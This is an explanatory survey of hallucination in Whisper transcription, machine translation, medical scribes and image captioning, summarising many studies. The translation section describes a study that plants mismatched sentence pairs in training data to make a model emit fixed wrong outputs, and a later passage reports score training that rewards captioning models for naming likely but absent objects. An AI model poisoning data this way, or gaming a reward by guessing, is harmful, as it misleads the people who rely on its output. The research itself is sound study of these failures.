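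The headline rate of 40% should not travel without its counting rule. Whisper estimates the probability that a window contains no speech. By default it drops the text only if that probability is above 0.6 and the text's average log probability is also below −1, so an invention that the model rates as probable gets through. Researchers apply this filter differently, or not at all. Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025), in *Calm-Whisper*, count any output. Here are three results for one model, Whisper large-v3, on one set of 8,732 short city sounds:

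| Study | What counts as a hallucination | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Any text at all | 99.97% |
| Aparin and colleagues | Text that passes the two-part filter | 95.98% |
| *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* | Text left after dropping every output with a no-speech probability above 0.6 | 76.08% |

The measured hallucination rate depends on whether punctuation counts. On 42 clips of quiet room noise, *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* found words in 62% of the outputs and some text, sometimes only a full stop, in all of them. The hallucinated words also vary between datasets. In the test by Wang and colleagues, Whisper transcribed 55% of the city sounds as "so", which makes up under 4% of the hallucinations in the larger collection.

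The choice of audio matters even more than the counting rule. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* searched several public collections for long loops and for words where a speech detector finds no voice. It found them in 55% of AudioSet clips, in 0.4% of clips cut to fit the speech in a podcast and YouTube collection, and in 0.01% of a collection of carefully read speech.

### Why a half-told story gets a different ending

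Sign-offs dominate the noise study but are a small minority in the interviews, where all forms of false authority together make up 8%. The most likely reason is that the model had a different context to continue.

When the recording is pure noise, the decoder has no earlier words to build on, only audio with nobody speaking, and in the training data such audio seems to come with thanks and credits. In the interviews, Whisper had usually transcribed a sentence correctly before the invented text began, so the next words had to follow from that sentence as well as from the audio. A recipe continued as a recipe, a sentence about a rescuer led to one about a worker who "sustained critical shock", and the sentence about the boy with the umbrella led to a longer, bloodier story about an umbrella. The Cinderella example falls between these two cases, since a voice trailing off may resemble the end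 of a video.

*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* offers a rough check. Its list of stock phrases exactly matched 54% of large-v3's outputs on real clips without speech, but only about 18–22% of outputs on speech clips from the same collection. The comparison looks stronger than it is, partly because an output that contains real speech can rarely match a stock phrase exactly. Most of the list also came from Barański and colleagues, who also used AudioSet, so the test may include some of the clips that produced the list.

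The contrast in content between the two studies is probably real, but their detection methods make it larger. Koenecke and colleagues looked for text that changed between runs, and stock phrases are less likely to change. When Barański and colleagues mixed speech with noise, they counted only loops and phrases already on their list, so they would have missed a newly invented continuation of a story.

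### Removing the phrases or removing the silence

Because the same phrases recur, one remedy is to delete them afterwards. Barański and colleagues listed outputs that had occurred more than four times and to which a language model built from Wikipedia assigned a low probability. These criteria exclude "so" and "thank you", which people often do say, but they also exclude the most common hallucination. The researchers' program collapses loops and then deletes every listed phrase.

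The other remedy is to run a separate speech detector beforehand and pass on only the parts with a voice. The researchers compared the two on speech with new noises attached, giving these word error rates where the noise did not overlap the speech:

| Treatment | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 104.8% |
| Whisper's own option for skipping long silences | 39.8% |
| Loop removal and phrase list | 17.1% |
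| Silero speech detector | 8.0% |
| Speech detector, loop removal and phrase list | 6.5% |

The first rate exceeds 100% because Whisper inserted so many words. The study also reports that the phrase list reduced detected hallucinations to zero, but this result was guaranteed because the study used the same list to detect them. The 17.1% figure gives a better idea of what remains.

How well either remedy works depends on the details. An older speech detector, WebRTC, left the word error rate at 68.3%. The projection study's own phrase list, built from a much smaller set of sounds, lowered the hallucination rate on the city recordings only from 76.1% to 75.4%. Wang and colleagues point out that a recent version of the Silero detector was right on only 61% of clips in ESC-50, a collection of environmental sounds. It is also not clear that a speech detector would help with most of the interview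 cases, where a person is speaking in the recording.

Prompting a language model to detect hallucinations in transcripts works poorly. In *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (2026), the best prompt reached an F1 score of 58.7% when the model could also see the correct transcript. (F1 combines the share of hallucinations found with the share of flagged cases that were right.) Performance fell to 32.8% without the correct transcript, which is when a detector is most needed.

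### Where in the network the text comes from

Whisper uses an encoder to turn audio into vectors and a decoder to write text from those vectors and the words it has already written. Since the decoder acts as a language model, researchers looked there first for the cause of these errors.

Each decoder layer of Whisper large-v3 has 20 attention heads, small units that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on. When Wang and colleagues switched off heads 1, 6 and 11, the hallucination rate on city sounds fell from 99.97% to 24.10%, while the word error rate on clean audiobook recordings rose from 2.12% to 3.57%. They concluded that these three heads account for over 75% of the hallucinations.

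That claim is slightly oversimplified. The experiment switches off the heads with those numbers in all 32 decoder layers, which is 96 of the 640 heads, and head 6 in one layer has no obvious connection to head 6 in the next. The effects also aren't additive, since switching off heads 1 and 11 together left more hallucinations than switching off head 1 alone.

The researchers then retrained only those heads on 105 hours of noise paired with blank transcripts. Hallucinations fell to 15.51%, and the word error rate rose only to 2.19%. Retraining the whole decoder the same way almost eliminated hallucinations, but the model could no longer transcribe speech and its word error rate was 100%.

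The projection study edits the decoder's internal state as it runs. It compares noises that produced text with noises that Whisper correctly rejected, and finds the few directions in which the decoder's vectors differ most. If h is the vector at one layer and the rows of B are those directions, the method replaces h with

h − α(hBᵀ)B

where α sets the strength. With α = 1 and a single direction (1, 0), the vector (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). For large-v3 the study removes four directions out of 1,280, at layer 28. Edits to early layers did little, while edits to middle and late layers worked well. The edit raises the model's own estimate that nobody is speaking, and the usual filter then discards the text.

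Some real speech goes with it, so the study also tests a gated version, which makes the edit only when Whisper already gives at least a 5% chance that there is no speech:

| Large-v3 with | Noise clips with text (average of three sets) | Word error rate, clean speech | Real speech rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 47.2% | 4.06% | 0.04% |
| Edit always on | 0.85% | 12.95% | 10.50% |
| Gated edit | 4.09% | 6.17% | 2.86% |
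| WhisperX, with a speech detector | 5.24% | 2.67% | 0% |

The edit that worked on one set of sounds also worked on two others without adjustment, so these hallucinations seem to share an internal signature. The edit is less impressive as a practical fix, because the external speech detector removed nearly as many hallucinations without harming real speech.

The encoder also contributes to these errors. Aparin and colleagues studied only the encoder and found that a simple classifier could often tell from its output which noises would lead to text. They re-expressed each layer's numbers as thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and then adjusted ten of these in two layers. This cut large-v3's hallucination rate from 86.9% to 27.3%. English transcription got moderately worse, but the character error rate on one Chinese test rose from 9% to 60%, partly because they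 had borrowed features that were probably learned without any Chinese speech.

Studies of other recognisers also point to the encoder. In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) bypassed parts of the encoder in two models unrelated to Whisper. Bypassing the final block changed the transcript of nearly every utterance, while bypassing a middle one had little effect. They call a failure at this stage a precondition for hallucination but do not claim it is the full cause. Wang and colleagues also tested a recogniser that matches slices of audio to characters and has no language-model decoder, and it still produced text for 13.5% of the city sounds.

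Interventions at quite different points all work to some degree because the signal has to pass through each one, and blocking it anywhere reduces the output. A successful fix at one point therefore doesn't show that the fault began there.

### Quiet models and mute models

Retraining on noise with blank transcripts can teach a model to write less even when there is speech. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* measured this in a Whisper variant that Malaysian developers had trained partly on non-speech audio. The variant wrote words for 17% of the silent clips, against 62% for large-v3. But when synthetic voices spoke the stock phrases, it recovered only 41% of them, against 70% for large-v3. It also left out the speech entirely in 58% of clips with deliberately repeated words.

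In terms of Bayes' rule, this kind of training raises the prior probability of a blank transcript for every recording. A better fix would make the model rely more on the audio. The same study tried to do this by adding 22,845 synthetic recordings in which a voice speaks a stock phrase, so that the model could only use the audio to determine whether to write the phrase. It trained 33 pairs of models, with one model in each pair trained on these recordings and the other trained without them. Adding the recordings reduced invented words on real audio without speech in 31 pairs and improved the recovery of spoken phrases in 32.

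The best model wrote words for one of the 42 silent clips, down from 26, and recovered 83% of the spoken phrases. It still wrote words for 48% of the real recordings without speech, and it transcribed a 58-language test set less accurately than the original. These results are probably the most direct evidence that the errors come from a poor balance between prior and audio, and that nobody has fully corrected it yet.

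The study also warns that models trained on Whisper's transcripts may inherit the fault. Developers often run Whisper on unlabelled recordings, remove the hallucinated transcripts, and train a new model on the rest. The training data then contains no examples of silence paired with a blank transcript. This is plausible, but the study does not test any of the successor models it names, and Wang and colleagues cite a finding that one of them, Distil-Whisper, hallucinates less than Whisper on long recordings.

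### Newer recognisers

Many recent recognisers feed the audio into a large language model already trained on text alone. If hallucination came simply from too much language modelling, as Koenecke and colleagues suspected in Whisper, these systems should hallucinate more. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) compared five of them with three Whisper models and an older recogniser that has no language model.

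The newer recognizers mostly did better. When the researchers blanked out chunks of the recordings, Whisper inserted 51,797 extra words, 86% of them in loops, while the newer recognizers inserted about 38 times fewer. The exception was the Granite family, which compresses the audio heavily before passing it to the language model. Its transcripts contained loops again. A strong prior apparently does little damage as long as the language model receives enough of the audio.

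The same study found that Whisper invents more text for some speakers than for others. On 511 recordings of Indian-accented English, large-v3 inserted 9.6 extra words for every 100 spoken, against about one for American accents. All five newer models inserted fewer than 3.1 on the Indian-accented recordings. Most of Whisper's insertions were loops or filler, but about 9% changed the meaning, as when "grow sea monkeys" became "go and see what happens". The smaller, medium-sized Whisper model inserted only 1.5 words per 100, so the larger model's size did not prevent these errors.

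Some developers report far lower rates on ordinary speech. *NIM4-ASR* (2026) gives 0.014% for several recent recognisers on English, and up to about 1.8% in the worst results on song lyrics and mixed-language speech. The English rate is a hundredth of the 1.4% from AphasiaBank, but the two rates are not comparable because their definitions differ too much. *NIM4-ASR* counts a transcript only if it is over 50% longer than the true one and shares almost no words with it. The Cinderella transcript keeps every word the speaker said, so it would not count, and neither would the one with the "terror knife".

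Newer systems may also omit speech. *AHELM* (2025), a broad test of audio models, found that OpenAI's GPT-4o Transcribe often left transcripts incomplete on sitcom dialogue with long pauses. Whether Whisper invents text also depends on its settings. In *Evaluating Speech-to-Text Systems with PennSound* (2025), some versions added text after the recording had ended, but this didn't happen in the main trial, which used OpenAI's newer options against hallucination.

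### Medical note-taking

AI scribes draft a doctor's note from the audio of a consultation, so they can make errors both in recognizing the speech and in writing the note. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial products and obtained 565 notes. A language model proposed possible errors. The same model and one from another company then tried to refute those it had rated important, and a third model broke ties. At least one error survived this process in 31.3% of the notes.

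Two of the products wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations. In one call the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not, and the note still contained an examination section describing the rash. Notes of ordinary consultations usually have such a section, so this looks like the same kind of error as a sign-off at the end of a silent recording. The products also invented patient identities and dates, which they could not have known because the researchers gave them no patient records. Without those two kinds of error, the rate was 24.8%.

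The rate depends strongly on how strict the reviewers are. Under a lenient instruction, the panel upheld 79.0% of a sample of proposed errors, compared with 9.3% under the strict one. The rate also depends on whether errors are counted per sentence or per note. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), a study with ties to a scribe vendor, doctors found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences in machine-written notes. That is far below 31.3%, but if errors occurred independently across sentences, about a quarter of 20-sentence notes would contain at least one.

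AI scribes are already in routine use. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports that the patient watchdog Healthwatch England found such mistakes in patients' records, and that none of the 27 scribes in use is regulated as a medical device.

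## Translation: religious, abusive and repeated sentences unrelated to the source

In July 2018 the technology site Motherboard reported that Google Translate returned a prophecy when a user typed "dog" 19 times and translated it from Maori into English. The output began with "Doomsday Clock is three minutes at twelve" and went on to mention the end times and the return of Jesus. Repetitions of "ag", entered as Somali, produced phrases about cubits, the name of the Lord and the sons of Gershon. These resemble Old Testament passages such as Exodus 27:18, which mentions a hundred cubits, and Numbers 3:18, which names Gershon's sons.

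Some users blamed these translations on ghosts, demons or leaked private messages. A Google spokesperson blamed the nonsense input and declined to say whether the training data included religious texts. Six months later Macduff Hughes, the head of Google Translate, gave a fuller answer in The Verge's *Google's head of translation on fighting bias in language* (January 2019). Hughes said that when such a model receives gibberish, it outputs something common in the target-language text it was trained on. For languages with little translated text on the web, that is often scripture, and for some of them the Bible was the first translated material Google found. If that material had been legal documents or flight manuals, the model would have produced legalese or flight instructions.

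Google's reliance on scripture was not unusual. Hutchinson (2024), in *Modeling the Sacred*, notes that language researchers often use translations of religious texts when data is scarce, although the translators often aimed to attract new followers.

Most English text is not scripture, but Hughes said that Google trained each language pair on whatever it could find for that pair. The relevant frequency for the English "dog" prophecy is therefore probably that of scripture among English sentences with a Maori counterpart. This is the contextual prior from the discussion of knowledge overshadowing, with "the source is Maori" as the context.

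Nobody seems to have counted how often gibberish produced religious text. The striking cases spread through stories such as Kelleher's (2018) *Google Translate's AI Is Rendering Gibberish Into Spooky Religious Prophecies* in Fortune. Motherboard also reported a bland case, in which "Why are the translations so weird", with its letters broken up and entered as Somali, became "It is a great way to make it so much better." Hughes was in a position to know the data but gave no figures.

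### Planting bad sentence pairs

Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, tested this kind of explanation by changing the training data. Translation models learn from pairs of sentences. Automatic tools gather many of these pairs from the web, and in some pairs the sentences don't match. The researchers hypothesized that the pattern of mismatches determines the kind of hallucination.

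Hallucinated translations can be detached or oscillatory. A detached hallucination is fluent but has little or no relation to the source. One model turned a German sentence about the need for rigorous controls into "blood alone moves the wheel of history", followed by a call to fight. An oscillatory hallucination repeats words or phrases without cause. A sentence about a factory's output reaching 30 million pizzas became a ramble about the United States that contains "has been in the" three times.

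The researchers started with 160,000 German–English sentence pairs and trained one model on these alone. For each of four other models they added about 21,000 mismatched pairs, roughly 12% of the enlarged training set:

- **Different sources, different translations:** 21,000 German sentences, each with its own unrelated English sentence.
- **Different sources, repeated translations:** 21 English sentences used 1,000 times each, always with a new, unrelated German sentence.
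- **Repeated sources, different translations:** 21 German sentences used 1,000 times each, always with a new, unrelated English sentence.
- **Repeated sources, repeated translations:** 21 German sentences, each with one fixed wrong translation, and every pair repeated 1,000 times.

Then they had each model translate the same 21 German sentences and checked the results by hand. They also scored each model on an ordinary test set with BLEU, which rates a translation from 0 to 100 by how much its word sequences overlap with those of a human translation.

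| Mismatched pairs added | BLEU, ordinary test | Exact copies of a training sentence | Repetitive output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.65 | 0 of 21 | 0 of 21 |
| Different sources, different translations | 33.75 | 0 of 21 | 0 of 21 |
| Different sources, repeated translations | 33.26 | 8 of 21 (38%) | 1 of 21 (5%) |
| Repeated sources, different translations | 34.03 | 0 of 21 | 16 of 21 (76%) |
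| Repeated sources, repeated translations | 33.89 | not applicable | not applicable |

The last model had learned the 21 wrong translations and reproduced all of them. The model in the third row also produced copies, although it had never seen the 21 German test sentences. It had seen a few English sentences so often, paired with so many different sources, that it produced them by default. For example, given a German sentence about an unpleasant situation to avoid in future, it wrote "the football player said that he had never experienced a victory like this".

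Repeating the sources had a different effect. When one German sentence is paired with a thousand unrelated translations in training, the model cannot predict any of them. The best it can do is probably to learn which words are common across them and string those together. For the same sentence about an unpleasant situation, this model produced another rambling translation about "the us" and "the past".

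The mismatches barely affected scores on the ordinary test set. Three of the four noisy models scored slightly above the clean one, so a developer watching only BLEU would not have noticed a problem. This is probably because the planted sentences came from a different collection than the test set. On the 21 German sentences, which did come from the planted collection, the score against correct translations fell from 20.59 for the clean model to 12.82 for the one with repeated translations. The model had apparently learned to produce its default outputs when a source resembled the bad data.

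Twenty-one sentences are too few to establish a rate. The effects were also weaker from English into German, with two exact copies and ten repetitive outputs. Still, a model is very unlikely to reproduce an unrelated training sentence word for word by accident.

The experiment supports Hughes's general point that frequent target text can become a default, but it doesn't reproduce the 2018 case. The experiment's sentences became defaults through incorrect pairings, while the scripture in Google's data was presumably paired with correct translations.

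### When one extra word breaks a translation

Raunak and colleagues also looked at which inputs are fragile. They trained ten models on random subsets of the 160,000 pairs, and defined how far a pair i is memorised as

mem(i) = average score on i when i was in the training data − average score on i when it was not

where the score measures how closely the output matches the reference translation. A high value means that the model translates the sentence well only if it has already seen the answer.

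One experiment compared the 100 most memorised sentences with 100 random others by putting 30 different common words, one at a time, in front of each. A sentence counted as producing a hallucination if its original translation was passable but the translation with an added word had almost no overlap with it. This happened to 51 of the memorised sentences and one of the random ones.

Plausibly, the model recognises a memorised sentence as a whole, so one stray word breaks the match. However, the size of the gap depends on the scoring. When the score counted only exact matches with the reference, the result was 8 against 4. The memorised sentences are also peculiar (one is "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble"), and the study does not separate the effect of peculiarity from that of memorisation.

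Guerreiro and colleagues tried similar disturbances on much larger models, using misspellings, changed capitals and inserted words. Hallucinations almost vanished for languages with plentiful training data. But how well a model translated the clean sentence barely correlated with whether it failed on the disturbed version.

### Abusive defaults in large models

The larger models in that study were mainly Meta's M2M-100 family, which translates between 100 languages and was trained on 7.5 billion sentences. The study also examined hallucinations on unaltered text, mostly sentences from Wikipedia. For languages with little training data, all the M2M models hallucinated on more than 10% of sentences on average. For pairs with almost no direct training data, such as Afrikaans to Zulu, the middle-sized model hallucinated on nearly half. Rates on medical text about COVID-19 were no higher than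 on Wikipedia.

Averages over 32 languages paired with English show how much the direction matters:

| Model | Parameters | Into English | Out of English |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMaLL100 | 0.3 billion | 0.22% | 1.02% |
| M2M, small | 0.4 billion | 1.76% | 6.15% |
| M2M, medium | 1.2 billion | 2.29% | 4.11% |
| M2M, large | 12 billion | 2.48% | 3.17% |

Larger M2M models hallucinate less overall, as the study concludes, but the improvement is all in translation out of English. The hallucination rate for translation into English rose with model size.

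Repetition was the main kind of hallucination in high-resource languages, while sentences unrelated to the source were more common in low-resource ones. Some of these unrelated sentences were abusive, and more than one in eight Tamil hallucinations contained a word from a list of toxic terms. These outputs shared much of their wording, and several models produced them for many different source sentences.

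Raunak and colleagues had deliberately produced this pattern with repeated translations. When the researchers searched the collections behind M2M's training data, they found reference translations that matched the toxic hallucinations exactly. This is stronger evidence than anyone has for Whisper's sign-offs. But the match was found afterwards, so it shows where the words came from, not how many false pairings it takes before a model produces a sentence by default.

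When a second model from the M2M family translated the same sentence, it corrected repetitive outputs more often than detached ones. The M2M models share their training data, so the second is likely to fall back on the same wrong outputs.

### From teacher to student

Developers often train a small translation model on the output of a large one, a method called distillation. If the large model (the teacher) defaults to a sentence unrelated to the source, that sentence will appear many times in the translations the small model (the student) learns from.

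Raunak and colleagues measured the first half of this process by having several teachers retranslate the original 160,000 German sentences. Among the 1% of pairs whose source and translation were least alike, they mainly counted translations that appeared with more than one source. The human translations contained 41 such cases. A teacher trained on clean data produced 120, and the teacher trained with repeated translations produced 688. Teachers trained with other kinds of noise produced between 119 and 136.

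Back-translation, a related method, has a model write artificial source sentences for real text in the target language. The team used a model trained with repeated translations to translate a million English sentences into German. Of the 10,000 results least like their originals, 7,280 were sentences the model had written more than once.

They did not train any students on this material, but SMaLL100, a student of the largest M2M model, gives an idea of what may happen. Guerreiro and colleagues found that it reproduces its teacher's toxic hallucinations word for word, but hallucinates far less than its teacher overall, so distillation does not have to increase hallucination. Its developers gave each language pair equal weight in training and used a smaller decoder, either of which could explain the improvement.

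Varying the teacher's output may help too. *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) trained students on several teacher translations of each sentence instead of one, which reduced hallucinations for most language pairs. The exception was English to Bambara, where the teacher was especially poor and using more of its translations increased hallucinations.

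### Where added abuse comes from

Abusive language in a translation can come from mistranslation as well as hallucination. *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the two. In one of its examples, the English word "gangly" was mistranslated into Catalan as a word for "bastard". In another, "I love being chubby" became a French sentence in which the speaker is a fat "chatte". That word has no counterpart in the English sentence, and it means a female cat but is also vulgar slang for female genitals.

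To measure both, they translated 472,991 English sentences into 164 languages with NLLB, a later Meta model. The sentences come from templates such as "I am a disabled parent", with nearly 600 descriptions of people. A toxicity word list found nothing in the English originals. In the translations it found toxic words in 0.36% of cases on average, and in up to 5% for some languages. (The researchers excluded languages above 5% because their word lists were faulty.)

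Descriptions built on invented words such as "blicket" and "tulver" had the highest rate of toxic words, which appeared in 3.0% of their translations, about eight times the average. A model that falls back on its prior when a source word carries no information would be expected to produce this pattern, but some of the supposedly invented words do carry information. "Doff" resembles a South African slang word for "stupid", and it had an unusually high rate in the full-sized model but not in a smaller version, perhaps because only the larger one had learned the slang. Terms for sexual orientation had the next highest rate, at 1.5%, often because the translation used the wrong register, as when "queer" became a slur in Spanish.

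The templates lead to far more abusive translations than ordinary text. Native speakers checked the flagged translations in eight language versions and confirmed thousands of cases in Basque and in Kinyarwanda. When the same model translated a standard set of general sentences into the same languages, they confirmed five cases in total. The reliability of the word lists varies by language. False alarms made up 59% of the flags in Simplified Chinese and 36% in Persian, but under 1% in Basque, Catalan, French and Spanish.

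If abuse came mainly from hallucination, toxic words should depend less on the source sentence than other words do. They depended only slightly less, with source contribution averaging 37.5% for toxic words and 39.0% for all words. The difference between toxic and other translations was statistically significant in 84% of the languages, but with so many sentences even a tiny difference can be significant. Among toxic words that correspond to a description in the source, 45.6% had a source contribution above 40%, the level below which the researchers suspect hallucination. A large part of the abuse therefore looks like mistranslation.

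They also checked whether the translation of a description stayed the same when the noun beside it changed. Translations with both a low source contribution and unstable wording made up 11.0% of all translations but 22.3% of the toxic ones. This combination is associated with toxicity but would be a poor way to detect it.

Changing the training data had a much larger effect. The researchers trained new models for the eight language versions, first on all the data and then without sentence pairs whose two sides contained different numbers of toxic words. Toxic detections fell from 1,167 to 129 in Basque, from 2,320 to 247 in Spanish and from 3,697 to 70 in Kinyarwanda. Across all eight, they fell 89%, from 17,080 to 1,853, with little loss of translation quality. A looser filter, removing only pairs that differed by more than one toxic word, helped much less, and in Basque it did not help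 at all. Whatever triggers the error, a model seems to add a toxic word only if its training data contains examples of that word where it doesn't belong.

### Language models as translators

General-purpose language models, which now do much translation, learn mostly from text without paired translations, and their errors look different. In 2023, Guerreiro and colleagues disturbed the input to ChatGPT and GPT-4. The failures were mostly answers in the wrong language, extra text, or statements that the sentence could not be translated. Sampling again fixed almost all of them, which suggests that the models could produce a good translation and missed it by chance.

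Such failures can be very rare in languages with plenty of training data. Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, tested ALMA-7B-R, a language model adapted for translation, on about half a million English news sentences. An automatic detector flagged 0.01% of its translations into German and 0.46% into Chinese. They then trained the model to prefer corrected translations to its own hallucinations, which cut the hallucination rate by 96% on average across five languages. The rate also fell by 89% in three languages not included in this training, so the model probably learned something general about keeping to the source and didn't just learn to avoid particular bad translations.

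The errors that remain can be hard to see. In *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, Vasileva and Sim (2026) describe failures their translation company encountered in commercial work. Some are familiar, such as an output that repeats the Italian for "wait" over and over. Others add only a word or two. An English sentence warned about "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" without naming a country, and the Dutch translation attributed the program to North Korea. The guess may well have been right, but the source doesn't support it, and the model filled the gap with the usual answer. Detectors that compare the overall meaning of the two sentences can miss an addition this small and relevant.

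Translation remains much worse for languages with little data. In *LLMs for Low-Resource Dialect Translation Using Context-Aware Prompting* (2025), annotators checked five language models on 200 sentences in each direction between Bangla and Sylheti, a related language of Bangladesh and India. They found hallucinated or inconsistent content in about 13–14% of outputs when the prompt included guidance on the dialect, and typically in 15–17% when it did not. Those rates are close to M2M's but rest on a looser definition of hallucination, so they don't show that language models produce sentences unrelated to the source as often as M2M does.

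### Prayer, insults and killing in 2026

The most recent evidence on content comes from Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* In May and June 2026, they used 2,100 pandemic-related sentences in 36 languages to test Google Translate, Microsoft Translator and five language models: GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers switched off reasoning in both GPT-5.4 versions, partly to save time and money.

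The researchers read through some of the language models' translations into English. In Dinka, spoken in South Sudan, and Kanuri, spoken around Lake Chad, hallucinations were common, and in many cases every sentence of medical conversation was invented. Many had religious themes. Others were racist, sexist, violent or false in ways that could endanger health:

| Source language and model | Meaning of the source | Part of the translation |
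|---|---|---|
| Nigerian Fulfulde, GPT-4o | The patient has a fever | "Prepare your mat, we are about to pray." |
| Dinka, Gemini | Some cities offered drive-in tests | "they were all remembered in prayer" |
| Dinka, GPT-5.4-mini | Patients with certain symptoms need screening | "People are lazy, foolish, and full of anger and hatred" |
| Dinka, Gemini | Antiseptic soap kills germs | "they should be killed immediately" |
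| Kanuri, GPT-5.4 | Surveillance powers need an end date | "The people have ten fingers and ten toes" |

This part of the study is qualitative and gives no rate for religious, abusive or violent output. Researchers looking for serious errors will naturally pick out striking ones. The published examples come from the three GPT models and Gemini, with none from Claude. The reading did not cover Google Translate or Microsoft Translator.

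In a separate rating exercise, four people each judged the same 42 Gemini translations from Dinka, and the share they called critical errors ranged from 38% to 60%. For Hindi, none of them put the share above 2.4%. Critical errors include misleading mistranslations as well as hallucinations, so these percentages are not hallucination rates.

The 2026 study did not examine any training data, so it does not establish that the prayers in its translations have the same origin as the scriptural output of 2018. Some of the less broken translations sound biblical. One from Lingala has "healers" for doctors, and another dates an event to "the 19th day of the third month". But a mat for prayer suggests Islam more than the Bible. Other errors point to ordinary association. A Kanuri sentence about face masks in Panama became one about the Panama Papers, the leaked records of offshore companies. Knowledge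 overshadowing predicts this kind of substitution.

Some of the better translations also shifted in tone. Gemini turned a sentence saying that many people considered a recession likely into a prediction that the economy "will truly collapse". Elsewhere the models made the text plainer, for instance by replacing technical terms with simple ones.

OpenAI's content filter makes the abusive output harder to count. It withheld 28% of GPT-5.4's translations from Dinka and 34% of GPT-5.4-mini's, often under labels such as hate speech, although the source sentences were about public health. Bansal and colleagues cannot tell whether the filter misjudged harmless text or the models had written something hateful. If they had, the researchers saw only part of the abusive output.

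The models sometimes gave no translation for a language they barely knew, rather than inventing fluent text. Claude declined to translate 62% of the Dinka sentences into English, typically explaining that it lacked reliable knowledge of the language. Gemini returned nothing for 55% of the sentences it was asked to translate from English into Dinka. But Claude did not decline consistently. When asked to translate a sentence about enzymes into Nigerian Fulfulde, it wrote a few words and then repeated "ko'e" until the output ended.

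## Image description: naming what is usual instead of what is shown

Whisper made up text for recordings without speech, and translation models did the same for languages they had barely been trained on. In both cases the model had little usable input. A photograph of a five-legged dog, by contrast, clearly shows how many legs the dog has. Models that describe images still often answer "four", so a strong prior can override even clear visual evidence.

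### A fork that wasn't there

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) reported early measurements in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*. They tested models that write one-sentence captions for photos from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which people have labelled 80 kinds of object and written several captions for each picture.

Their measure, CHAIR, checks every object in a caption against the labels and the human captions. An object that appears in neither counts as invented. The measure has two versions:

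CHAIRᵢ = invented objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIRₛ = captions with an invented object / all captions

One model wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" for a photo without a bench. One of the caption's three objects is invented, so its CHAIRᵢ is 1/3, and the caption counts as faulty for CHAIRₛ. Depending on the model, 7.4% to 17.7% of captions on the main test contained an invented object.

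A captioning model could invent an object because it misread the picture or because the word usually follows the words before it. To distinguish these causes, the researchers trained two helper models. One uses only the photo to estimate the probability that each object is present, and the probability it gives the invented object is the error's image consistency. The other uses only the caption so far to rank the possible next words. The error's language consistency is 1 divided by the invented word's rank, so a fourth-ranked word scores 0.25.

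A captioning model described one photo as "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", but the photo had no fork. A separate image model's top guesses for the photo were a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table. A language model's guesses for the caption's last word were "fork", "spoon" and "bowl". The word "fork" therefore came more from the wording of the caption than from the picture.

The researchers then removed parts of one captioning model, TopDown, step by step. The versions that invented more objects made errors closer to the language helper's predictions, while those that invented fewer made errors closer to the image helper's. In a simpler model, errors matched the language helper early in training and the image helper later, which suggests that the model learned to write fluent captions before it learned to use the picture.

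### Training on a caption score

Developers often finish training a captioning model by rewarding it for a high score on CIDEr, which compares its captions with human ones. This step raised TopDown's CIDEr score from 107.6 to 117.2, but the share of its captions with an invented object also rose, from 8.4% to 13.6%. Rohrbach and colleagues suspect that CIDEr penalises invented objects too lightly. If so, a model gains more from mentioning a likely object when it is there than it loses when it isn't, an incentive similar to that of the benchmarks that reward chatbots for guessing.

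After score training, three of the five models trained both ways named more objects that were not in the image, one stayed the same and one improved slightly.

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Plausible May Not Be Faithful*, repeated the comparison with larger models that had first learned from millions of images with text. About 10% of captions still contained an invented object. On COCO photos, score training now made little difference, raising the rate from 10.0% to 10.9% for the model VinVL and lowering it from 8.9% to 8.1% for OFA. On photos of unfamiliar kinds of object, however, VinVL's rate rose from 21.2% to 32.1% and OFA's from 10.2% to 12.4%. For a photo of a green bin with an orange face on it, VinVL described a painted face before score training and a picture of a dog afterwards.

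### Objects that usually appear together

The invented objects follow recognisable patterns. In the 2018 tests, furniture made up 20–50% of them, and the most common in nearly every model was a dining table, which often followed words like "sitting" or "top". Models also often invented a sink after the word "kitchen" and tended to invent a laptop when the photo showed a cat.

These are co-occurrence errors, in which one object leads the model to name another that often appears with it. The frequency that matters is again the one in similar pictures. Laptops are common in pictures of cats on desks, however common they are in photos overall. One invented object can also cause the model to invent another. When Rohrbach and colleagues blocked invented objects, the words that followed changed 47.3% of the time. In some captions, an invented dog had led to an invented frisbee.

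They also trained and tested models on another group's division of the photos, in which the object pairs in the test captions never appear together in the training captions. TopDown's rate rose from 8.4% to 11.3%. This suggests that the model had relied partly on familiar pairings, although the change in training photos may also have contributed to the rise.

More recent tests find the same weakness in vision-language models, which combine an image encoder with a large language model and can answer questions about a picture. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) measures how strongly two objects go together by their pointwise mutual information:

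PMI(a, b) = log [P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

If 2% of photos contained a keyboard, 3% a computer mouse and 1% both, the pair would be about 17 times as common as the 0.06% predicted by chance. The benchmark includes questions about an object in the photo, a random absent object, and an absent object that usually accompanies what is shown. Models do well on the first two and worse on the third.

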